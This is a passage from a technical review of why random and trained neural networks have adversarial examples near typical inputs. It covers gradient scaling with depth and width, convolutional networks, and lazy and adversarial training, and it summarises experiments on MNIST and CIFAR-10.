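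To keep the typical gradient constant, V must therefore be slightly larger than the infinite-width theory predicts. The correction is about 5/m for ReLU, and Caesar calculates about 8/m for tanh with B = 0.05. In tanh networks of width 64 with the uncorrected variance, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output. Using the corrected variance raised this ratio to 0.83.

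These fluctuations cancel out of the linearised distance in bias-free ReLU networks, but not in tanh networks with biases, where the output settles at a steady size while the logarithm of the gradient's length keeps changing randomly with depth. Caesar's estimates imply that at width 64, after 96 layers, a variation of one standard deviation changes both the gradient's length and the linearised distance by a factor of about 3.4 in either direction.

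### A nearly constant function with steep gradients

Bartlett and colleagues proved that some limit on depth is necessary for sign changes to exist near typical inputs. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with L ≥ d³ hidden layers, all of width m, where d is sufficiently large and

(Ld)^20 ≤ m ≤ e^√L.

With probability at least 0.9, all pairs of inputs x and y on the unit sphere satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · √(log d/d) · |f(x)|

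for an absolute constant C. The output is nearly constant over the sphere, so it has the same sign everywhere. For d = 784, the conditions would require at least 482 million layers and more than 10^231 neurons in each, so the theorem describes a limit, not a network that anyone could build.

The proof follows the images of two inputs through the layers. At V = 2, each layer almost preserves their lengths but brings them closer together. If they are a distance s apart, the next layer reduces that distance on average to at most about s(1 − s/1000). The enormous width keeps the random deviations small enough for this to hold for every pair of points on a fine grid at once.

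The kernel recursion gives a more precise rate. If θ_ℓ is the angle between the images of two inputs after ℓ layers, then at infinite width

cos θ_{ℓ+1} = [sin θ_ℓ + (π − θ_ℓ) cos θ_ℓ]/π.

For small angles, this becomes θ_{ℓ+1} ≈ θ_ℓ − θ_ℓ²/(3π). The angle shrinks more and more slowly, and Hayou and colleagues' asymptotic formula implies that it approaches 3π/L regardless of its initial value. Two orthogonal inputs are 29 degrees apart after 10 layers, 4.9 after 100 and 0.53 after 1,000. The cosine of the final angle is the correlation between the two outputs, so after 1,000 layers the outputs differ by about 1 percent of their typical size.

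This is compatible with the median linearised distance of 0.67, which holds at any depth, because a function can be almost constant and still have steep slopes, as long as the slopes keep changing direction. A very deep ReLU network computes roughly a constant times ‖x‖, plus steep ripples of very small height.

The range over which a gradient persists follows from the product formula for gradients at two inputs. The cosine between the gradients is the product of 1 − θ_ℓ/π over the layers, starting with the angle θ between the inputs themselves. For small θ this is approximately

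(1 + Lθ/(3π))^(−3).

The gradient thus stays nearly constant only for angles well below 3π/L, which correspond to distances well below 3π√d/L. At a fixed depth this range grows with d, so it contains the sign change when d is large enough. When L is much larger than √d, the gradient changes completely before a step along it reaches the linearised distance.

We can also calculate how much a straight step along the initial gradient changes the output of an infinitely wide network. The expected change is at most about 1.4√d/L standard deviations of the output when L is large. For d = 784, the results are:

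| Hidden layers | Angle between images of orthogonal inputs | Cosine between gradients at inputs 0.67 apart | Signs that the best straight step flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29° | 0.93 | over 99% |
| 100 | 4.9° | 0.51 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.53° | 0.02 | 3% |

An adversary who searches the whole sphere can do only slightly better. Dudley's theorem and Sudakov's inequality, applied to the infinitely wide network, show that the maximum height of the ripples is of order √(d log L)/L. Sign changes therefore become rare once the depth is well above √(d log d), which is far below d³. The decline with depth is harder to calculate at finite width.

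Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, found that at finite width the angle eventually shrinks exponentially. For small angles, the average of log sin²θ_ℓ falls at each layer by about

2θ_ℓ/(3π) + 2/m,

with a variance of about 8/m. The term 2/m is missing from the infinite-width recursion. It takes over once the angle is below about 3π/m, which happens when the depth reaches roughly the width. In 5,000 simulated networks of width 256, the measured angles after 30 layers were statistically indistinguishable from the prediction. Jakub and Nica also trained 45 architectures briefly on three image datasets, and those with smaller predicted angles at initialisation tended to be less accurate.

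Smooth activation functions slow the collapse. Hayou and colleagues show that on the edge of chaos, 1 − cos θ_L falls like 1/L for smooth functions such as tanh and like 1/L² for the ReLU. The angle θ_L therefore shrinks like 1/√L for the smooth functions, compared with 1/L for the ReLU.

### Skip connections and adversarial training

In the networks that Kumano and colleagues study, skip (or residual) connections change the growth factor from V/2 to 1 + V/2. This factor is above 1 for every V, so gradients can explode but never vanish.

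Without biases, skip connections leave the distribution of the linearised distance unchanged, because the output grows as fast as the gradient. With biases, they make the network more sensitive. In the earlier example with V = 1, B = 0.01 and 20 layers, they reduce the median linearised distance from 69 to 0.68, because the gradient now grows as fast as the biases' contribution to the output.

Skip connections delay the collapse of angles but don't prevent it. Hayou and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks with skip connections and no biases, 1 − cos θ_L still falls like 1/L², but with a larger constant. Their recursion gives a final angle of about (1 + 2/V) · 3π/L, which is three times the plain network's angle when V = 1.

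Kumano and colleagues developed this theory to study adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs to make it more robust. They define the adversarial loss as the largest change in the output that a perturbation of norm at most ε can cause. For a single output and ℓ2 perturbations, their upper bound on it is

ε · χ^(L/2).

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the bound is √(2d/π) times larger. The derivation uses the distribution of the gradient at one input to bound the largest gradient anywhere. The resulting error is modest in sufficiently wide networks without biases, because Dirksen and colleagues showed that the typical gradient size at one input and the largest anywhere differ only by a factor of about √log(eL) in these norms.

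Training that reduces the adversarial loss shrinks the weights and so reduces χ. In a plain network, χ must be close to 1 for gradients to survive many layers, so even a small reduction makes the gradients vanish. Kumano and colleagues conclude that deep, narrow plain networks are not adversarially trainable even with careful initialisation, although ordinary training works. Networks with skip connections remain trainable because their factor stays above 1.

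Width also helps a network keep its capacity during adversarial training. Kumano and colleagues measure capacity with the Fisher–Rao norm, and find that for a network of depth L and width m it is of order L − tL²/m after t training steps. Greater depth therefore raises the initial capacity but speeds up its loss, while greater width slows the loss. The theory covers only the early stages of training, but in their experiments width also had a significant effect on robustness after full training.

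### Why shared weights need different proofs

A convolutional layer divides its input into positions and applies the same weights at each one. Suppose there are N positions, each with c numbers, called channels, so that d = Nc. For example, a 224 × 224 colour image divided into 8 × 8 patches has N = 784 positions and c = 192 channels. The layer can be written as a single large matrix that contains many copies of the same few random weights.

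This repetition rules out a direct covering argument. If the input is the same at every position, the layer's outputs are too, so there is only one independent output per output channel. With 192 output channels, concentration then fails with probability roughly e^(−192), up to constants in the exponent. A grid over all inputs has exponentially many points in d = 150,528, too many for a union bound with this failure probability.

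Gaussian conditioning has a related problem in convolutional layers, because they multiply the same matrix by a different vector at each position. If there are at least as many positions as the matrix has columns, these products generally determine the matrix completely, so no fresh randomness remains.

### Isoperimetry on rotations

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) avoids both problems by using only a symmetry of the first layer. Applying the same rotation U to the channel vectors at all positions is equivalent to replacing the first weight matrix W with WU. If W is Gaussian or random orthogonal, WU has the same distribution as W. The sign of a random network's output at a fixed input x is therefore distributed like the sign of its output at a randomly rotated copy of x.

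Suppose every activation function is odd, meaning σ(−t) = −σ(t), as tanh is, and there are no biases. Then f(−x) = −f(x). If c is even, reversing the sign of every coordinate is a rotation, so the output is nonnegative for at least half of all rotations and nonpositive for at least half.

An isoperimetric inequality implies that if a set contains at least half of all rotations of c-dimensional space, all but a fraction e^(−(c−2)ε²/32) of the rotations lie within a distance ε of it. Almost every rotation is therefore close to one that gives the opposite sign. A small change in the rotation changes the input only slightly, so a nearby input gives the opposite sign.

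To state the distance, let X be the c × N matrix whose columns are the channel vectors of x, and let ‖X‖ be the largest factor by which X stretches a vector. For any τ > 0, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), the output at x is zero or a sign change lies within

τ‖X‖/√(c − 2).

‖X‖ is at most ‖x‖, with equality when all positions hold the same vector. For a typical random input, ‖X‖ is of order ‖x‖/√min(c, N), so if N ≤ c there is a sign change at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d.

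The bound is weak when there are few channels. A layer that scans the raw pixels of a colour image has only three channels, and the guaranteed distance then usually exceeds the input's length. For the 8 × 8 patches, the distance guaranteed with probability one half is 0.48‖X‖, which is about 5 percent of the input's length for independent random pixels and up to 48 percent for an image whose patches all look alike.

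The theorem holds for later layers of any width or depth, whether or not they are random. An odd network without biases can't become constant the way ReLU networks do, because its outputs at x and −x always have opposite signs.

With a fully connected first layer there is only one position, and the rotated copies of x fill a sphere. The classical isoperimetric inequality then gives a sharper result. Of all sets that cover half a sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points within a given distance of it, and a linear function is positive on one hemisphere and negative on the other. An odd network therefore has a sign change or a zero within any given distance at least as often as a random linear function. The median distance to the nearest such point is at most about 0.67 at any width and depth, so nonlinearity cannot make such a network more robust than a random linear function.

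ReLU networks are not odd, so the proof must show separately that both signs occupy a large enough share of the rotations. Daniely does this for convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth, with no upper limit on width, provided the number of channels in every layer is much larger than log d. The failure probability is about 2e^(−τ²/log² c), up to a constant in the exponent. The proof shows that a nearby sign change exists but doesn't identify a direction.

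### Separating a convolution into frequencies

Daniely and Mehalel prove that, for an input with no coordinate larger than 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the network's output with probability at least 0.95. If most coordinates are of size about 1, this length is of order ‖x‖/√d, the same as for fully connected networks.

The main tool is a bound on how much a convolutional layer can stretch a vector. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so it turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency and mixes only the channels. The layer's matrix therefore splits into blocks, one for each frequency, and each block acts on a space of at most 2c dimensions.

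In the example with 8 × 8 patches, this replaces one space of 150,528 dimensions with several hundred spaces of at most 384. A grid over each smaller space has few enough points that the randomness in the weights is sufficient to control all of them. Daniely and Mehalel show that each block violates the required bounds with probability at most 0.01/N. A union bound over at most N frequencies then shows that, with probability at least 0.99, all the layer's singular values (the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions) lie between two positive constants. The proof of the main theorem uses only the upper constant.

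To show that the gradient has at least constant length, they bound the sum of the squared entries of the convolutional layers' Jacobian. This sum equals the average squared length of the Jacobian's product with a vector of random signs, so it is enough to follow such vectors through the layers.

The change in the gradient can be bounded without a grid over inputs. No layer stretches vectors by more than a constant factor, so a step of constant length changes each layer's input sums by a vector of at most constant length. If σ″ is bounded, the squared changes in the slopes also sum to at most a constant. Backpropagation multiplies the slope changes by the entries of the gradient, the largest of which tends to zero as the number of positions grows. The change in the gradient therefore becomes small compared with the length of the gradient.

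This argument explains why the theorem requires a smooth activation function, because the slope of a ReLU can jump however little its input sum changes. Daniely and Mehalel also require that σ′(t) and σ′(−t) are never both close to zero. Smooth versions of the ReLU meet this condition, but tanh does not, because its slope vanishes in both directions. The results for convolutional networks therefore cover different cases:

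| | Daniely, odd activation | Daniely, ReLU | Daniely and Mehalel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation functions | Odd, such as tanh | ReLU | Smooth versions of the ReLU |
| Depth | Any | Constant | Constant |
| Channels | Many in the input | Many in every layer | Many in every layer, at most N, with limited growth between layers |
| Distance to a sign change | Up to order ‖x‖/√c | Up to order ‖x‖/√c, with a logarithmic factor | Order ‖x‖/√d |
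| Finds the perturbation | No | No | Yes, with one gradient step |

### Random weights and random inputs

Older explanations of adversarial examples apply isoperimetry to the inputs instead of the weights. As Daniely describes, their conclusion that most inputs lie near a decision boundary holds for any classifier, trained or untrained, that divides a sphere, ball or cube into sizeable parts.

But the conclusion applies to inputs spread evenly over the whole sphere, and natural images occupy a small and unusual part of it. Most of the sphere could be close to a classifier's boundary even if no natural image is. Later work extended the argument to data from certain generative models, but this still requires an assumption about the data.

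The theorems on convolutional networks apply to both photographs and noise, provided the inputs meet their conditions on the sizes of coordinates or channel vectors. Daniely's symmetry argument fails once training has fitted the first layer to particular directions in the data, because rotating the weights then changes their distribution. The proof of Daniely and Mehalel also relies on independent Gaussian weights. Isoperimetry over inputs still holds after training, but to cover trained networks these proofs need a further argument that the weights still behave like random ones.

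## Measurements on untrained and trained networks

Theorems about random weights do not show whether trained networks keep the sensitivity of untrained ones, but experiments can. The experiments that accompany these theorems date from 2018 to 2022 and used small networks and mostly small images.

### Gradient steps and attacks in untrained networks

Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one to six hidden layers of equal width m. For random inputs x of length √d, they searched for the smallest η such that adding η∇f(x) to the input flipped the sign of the output, stopping at |η| = 20. They averaged η and the gradient norm over 100 networks with 100 inputs each, and computed flip rates from 10,000 samples.

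Both averages stayed roughly constant as d and m varied, at every depth, as the single-input law predicts. For one wide layer of ReLUs, the law gives a gradient norm of about 0.71 and an average |η| of about 1.1, whatever the input dimension. With one hidden layer, the output changed sign for every sample once d and m exceeded 50. Deeper networks also reached a flip rate of 100 percent, but only at larger d and m. This fits the theory, since the gradient stays nearly constant over a shorter distance in a deeper network.

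The flip rate by itself is weak evidence that the perturbations were small. With a gradient norm of 0.71, the limit on η allows a step of length 14, which is twice the length of an input with d = 50. The average η is more informative, although it leaves out samples in which no step produced a flip.

A search along the gradient can't find shorter perturbations in other directions, so De Palma and colleagues ran standard attack algorithms, four for the ℓ1 norm and three each for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and kept the shortest perturbation any of them found. Their networks included a small residual network, two convolutional networks and a fully connected one. The inputs were colour images with random pixel values between 0 and 1, and the perturbed values had to stay in that range. For each input dimension, they attacked 200 random networks at 10 inputs each.

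For d above about 100, the median distance grew like √d in the ℓ1 norm, stayed constant in ℓ2 and shrank like 1/√d in ℓ∞, as the theorem predicts up to logarithmic factors. The theorem is about infinitely wide networks, but the experiment shows that networks of ordinary width follow the same scaling. The measured distances are only upper bounds, because an attack can miss the nearest sign change, but the theorem gives lower bounds that depend on d in nearly the same way.

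### Before and after training

Daniely and Schacham trained networks with one to seven hidden layers of 100 neurons to tell odd from even MNIST digits. They then used gradient descent on the input to search near 1,000 images for points where the network's output changed sign. The images had the usual Euclidean norm of 28, and for most of them the search found such a point within a few units.

A distance of 3 would be 11 percent of the image's length and more than four times the untrained median of 0.67. Training may therefore have made these networks somewhat less sensitive, but the experiment included no untrained networks for comparison.

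De Palma and colleagues made that comparison using their residual architecture and the ℓ1 norm. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, so that both tasks had two classes. In each attack, they tried to change the network's prediction, whether or not it was correct.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Odd or even digit | Two groups of five classes |
| Passes through the training data | 15 | 25 |
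| Training accuracy | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Test accuracy | 99.4% | 82.5% |
| Effect of training on distances, random images | Shorter | Shorter |
| Effect of training on distances, dataset images | No significant change | Shorter |

On CIFAR-10, training reduced the distances by a factor of about three. Training did not change their order of magnitude in either case.

Training also left the distribution of distances partly unchanged. In an untrained network, the chance of a sign change within a short distance r is proportional to r. After training, the share of random images with a sign change within r still grew linearly with r, except at the largest distances. For training and test images, the growth was linear except at the smallest and largest distances. Trained networks classify most of these images with high confidence, so few of them lie very close to a boundary.

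De Palma and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the datasets. MNIST digits have a uniform background and similar sizes, which may make it easier for a network to place them far from a boundary. The CIFAR-10 networks overfitted, with training accuracy 16.3 percentage points above test accuracy, and may have relied on noise-like signals. Networks trained by gradient descent are also known to be less robust than those trained by Bayesian inference, to which the guarantee for untrained networks can carry over. The experiment did not vary any of these factors separately.

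They conjecture that a similar guarantee holds after ordinary training if the labels look typical of the randomly initialised network. Some condition on the labels is necessary, because a network that memorises two nearly identical training images with different labels must put a decision boundary between them.

### Gradients that grow with image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grows like √d after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which multiplies d by up to 64 and √d by up to 8. They trained one convolutional network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength, all with the same number of parameters.

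After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d. Networks trained on larger images were also more vulnerable to a fixed change per pixel, although their accuracy did not depend on image size.

Copying pixels adds no information, so the task does not require larger gradients. A network could average each block of copies and classify the resulting small image. Each of k copies would then receive 1/k of the original pixel's gradient, so the ℓ1 norm would be the same at every size. The growth must therefore come from how the networks process the images.

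Adversarial training weakened the growth of vulnerability with image size and, when strong enough, removed it. Accuracy hardly fell until the growth had nearly disappeared. A second experiment used about 80,000 ImageNet images in 12 classes, at 256 pixels per side and in reduced versions. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way, but this time adversarial training gave higher accuracy at full resolution than on the reduced images for the same level of vulnerability.

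In a separate experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, single-step attacks or repeated attacks. Vulnerability to changes of 0.5 percent of the pixel range depended on the average gradient norm in almost the same way for all these methods. For such small changes, the trained networks were therefore still close enough to linear for the gradient to predict vulnerability.

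During training, the gradient norm fell on training images but rose on test images, and the gap grew like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training points, networks tend to return to the gradient properties they had at initialisation. Another possible explanation is the loss function. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the network's outputs multiplied by factors that vanish when the network is confident and correct, so it can be small on training images even if the outputs are as sensitive there as elsewhere.

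### Weights that training leaves unchanged

Training leaves some of the initial randomness in a fully connected first layer unchanged. Without weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of the training inputs. For example, if a corner pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the weights attached to it never change. More generally, if all the training inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, the components of the first-layer weights orthogonal to that subspace keep their initial values.

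The single-input law then has a counterpart for trained networks. Let x be any input in the subspace, and let η now stand for the gradient of the trained network's output with respect to the first layer's input sums at x. Neither training nor the evaluation at x uses the orthogonal components of the weights, so η is independent of them. The part of the input gradient orthogonal to the subspace is therefore exactly

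‖η‖z/√d,

where z is a standard Gaussian vector in the d − r orthogonal dimensions.

With CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels per side, r is at most 3,072 and d is 196,608, so over 98 percent of the dimensions are orthogonal to the data. If ‖η‖ is about the same at every image size, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows like √d after training, as it does before. Adversarial training can remove this growth because perturbed images leave the subspace, so their gradients change the remaining weights.

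This argument does not cover the convolutional networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose small filters receive nearly every kind of local pattern. It also does not determine the distance to a sign change, because training can increase |f(x)| relative to ‖η‖.

### Why lazy training preserves the sensitivity

Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that a single gradient step still flips the sign after lazy training. Their theorem covers one hidden layer of ReLUs with fixed output weights ±1/√m. In the scaling used here, each hidden weight vector starts with length about 1 and may move by at most C₀/√(md), where C₀ is a constant. The width must satisfy

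d^2.4 ≤ m ≤ C·exp(d^0.24)

for another constant C, and m must also be at least of order log(1/γ). For any fixed input x, with probability at least 1 − γ, a gradient step of constant length then flips the sign for every allowed choice of hidden weights at once.

Because the theorem covers all these networks simultaneously, the training algorithm and the labels make no difference. Even adversarial training can't produce a robust network within this set. Wang and colleagues point out that this seems to conflict with the assumption, used in an earlier convergence proof for adversarial training, that a robust classifier exists close to the initial weights.

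The proof shows that the three bounds for random networks survive the movement of the weights:

- **The output stays bounded.** Each input sum w_i·x changes by at most C₀/√m. The m neurons have output weights of size 1/√m, so f(x) changes by at most C₀.
- **The gradient stays long.** The movement of the weight vectors changes the gradient directly by at most C₀/√d. It also switches some neurons on or off, but only those with an initial input sum within C₀/√m of zero. There are only about C₀√m such neurons, and their effect on the gradient vanishes as d and m grow.
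- **The gradient stays nearly constant around x.** A similar count limits how many neurons can switch when the input and the weights both move.

The initial weights alone determine which neurons are close enough to zero to switch, so the proof doesn't need a union bound over all the networks that training might produce.

Lazy training fits the labels by changing the outputs, while the gradient at a given input stays nearly the same as before training. Both can happen because inputs have large norm, so a slope of only C₀/√d, sustained over a distance of √d, changes the output by C₀. An adversary can ignore this learned slope and follow the much steeper one from random initialisation.

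A corollary covers most inputs of a single network. For any distribution of inputs on the sphere, with probability at least 1 − 10γ, at least 90 percent of inputs have a misclassified point within about this distance. This holds whatever the true label is, because f has opposite signs at the two ends of the step, so it must misclassify one of them.

The width condition is far from practical. For d = 784, it requires at least 9 million neurons but allows at most about 140C, where C is an unspecified constant. If C were 1, a network could meet both limits only for d above about 3 million.

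The Gaussian description of wide networks also extends beyond initialisation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) applies the joint Gaussian law of hidden states and input gradients to trained networks.

### How far the weights have to move

Wang and colleagues also trained networks of width 1,000 to 100,000 to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with images reduced to between 25 and 784 pixels. They stopped training if any weight vector moved further than the lazy limit, with C₀ between 10 and 40. Every network still had a test error below 1 percent. The shortest gradient step that flipped the sign of the output, as a share of the input's length, fell roughly as 1/√d. This step was longer when C₀ was larger.

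A second experiment used adversarial training and moved the weights back inside the limit after every update. With m = 1,000 and C₀ = 10, the networks resisted perturbations up to a length of about 5 in the scaling used here, and accuracy fell to zero just above that. This threshold stayed about the same as d varied, consistent with the predicted scaling. But even within the lazy limit, training made the networks several times more robust. At d = 784, a length of 5 is 18 percent of the input's length, while in an untrained network a step half as long flips about 99 percent of signs.

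They then fixed d = 784 and the perturbation length at 5.6, and varied C₀, which controls how far the weights could move. Robust accuracy fell rapidly to zero as C₀ dropped below about 25. Above this value, adversarial training produced networks that resisted the attack completely. At m = 1,000, the transition corresponds to moving each hidden weight vector by only about 3 percent of its length.

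Such a small movement can matter because the learned changes point in a common direction, whereas the initial weights are random. Suppose two classes are centred at v and −v, with ‖v‖ = 28 and d = 784. A random linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1 has an output of typical size 1 at v. Adding a learned component of length 0.1 along v changes that output by 2.8 but barely changes the length of the gradient. The typical distance from v to the boundary therefore rises from 0.67 to about 2.8.

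The theorem describes the limit of large d, so the results at C₀ = 25 do not contradict it. At d = 784, the bound C₀/√d on the learned slope is 0.9, which exceeds the initial gradient norm of 0.71, so the random part of the gradient need not dominate. The test is also easy, because the digits 0 and 1 look very different.

### Initial weight scale and training time

In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025), the starting weights themselves vary. The paper mainly concerns graph neural networks, which process data such as papers linked by citations, but one theorem covers ordinary deep networks. If gradient descent approaches weights W_ℓ* from initial weights W_ℓ(0), then after t training epochs an input change of length ε changes the output by at most

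ε · ∏_ℓ (2^t ‖W_ℓ(0)‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W_ℓ*‖),

where the product runs over all the weight matrices and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector.

The bound increases with both the initial scale and the number of epochs t. However, a larger upper bound does not imply a more sensitive network, and this bound soon becomes very loose. After ten epochs, each layer contributes a factor of over 1,000 times its initial norm. With small learning rates, the bound can grow much more slowly with t. If the loss is also assumed to be strongly convex, the influence of the initial weights fades as training continues.

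Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer graph networks on two citation datasets and let an attacker alter 10 to 40 percent of the links. Attacks succeeded more often when the initial weights had a larger variance, with a difference of between 5 and 15 percent for the larger attacks. With more training epochs, accuracy under attack first rose and then fell, while accuracy without an attack levelled off.

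They also compared several initialisation methods for an ordinary network on MNIST. All gave similar accuracy on unperturbed images, but under an attack of size 0.1 the accuracy of the best and worst differed by about 60 percentage points. This is direct evidence that starting weights can affect a trained network's sensitivity, though it comes from one small network and one dataset.

In a ReLU network without biases, the initial weight scale does not affect how far an untrained network's input must move to change the sign of the output, so any effect of that scale must arise during training. One plausible mechanism is that larger initial weights leave a larger random component in the final gradient, because training adds a learned component of limited size. Large initial weights also tend to make training lazier, meaning that the weights change less relative to their initial size.

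Longer training has no consistent effect on robustness across these studies. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that continuing to train after the training loss had levelled off could improve test accuracy but make the network much more vulnerable, so stopping early acted as a defence. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites research in which longer training improved robustness, and proves that it does so in a minimal case.

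Their network has one input, two ReLU neurons with biases and two training points, at −1 and 1. Once both points have the right sign, gradient descent moves the boundary towards the midpoint, which is the most robust position. After t steps the boundary is at approximately

c/ln t,

where the constant c depends on the initial weights and biases and is almost never exactly zero. Halving the remaining error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Training eventually removes the influence of the initial weights in this network, but so slowly that some of it remains after any practical amount of training.

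### Sensitivity that training creates

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that gradient flow on the weights is biased towards non-robust networks. This bias would produce adversarial examples even if training erased all trace of the initial weights.

The direction of the bias depends on the setting. For networks like the one above, gradient flow tends towards solutions that satisfy the first-order conditions for fitting every training point with the smallest possible weights. Smorodinsky et al. cite Frei et al. and Melamed et al., who found that some of these solutions are less robust than other available ones. Smorodinsky et al. also cite a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds networks that resist perturbations of constant size when the data are clustered and the activation is a polynomial version of the ReLU.

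Initialisation does not fully explain the sensitivity of trained networks. Adversarial training does not change the starting distribution of the weights, yet it removed the growth of sensitivity with image size in experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and produced robust digit classifiers in experiments by Wang and colleagues. However, Wang and colleagues found that it worked only when the weights could move far enough from their starting values, and the MNIST comparison by Ennadir and colleagues shows that the starting weights have a large effect under ordinary training.

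The similar distances before and after training are harder to interpret. A trained network could be sensitive because it kept its random gradient, or because training replaced that gradient with a different one of similar length. Gradient norms and distances cannot distinguish between these cases, but the angle between the gradients at the same input before and after training could. Under lazy training, this angle should be close to zero in the limit of large d and m. If training had replaced the random gradient with one arising from unrelated learned features, the two gradients would be nearly perpendicular.
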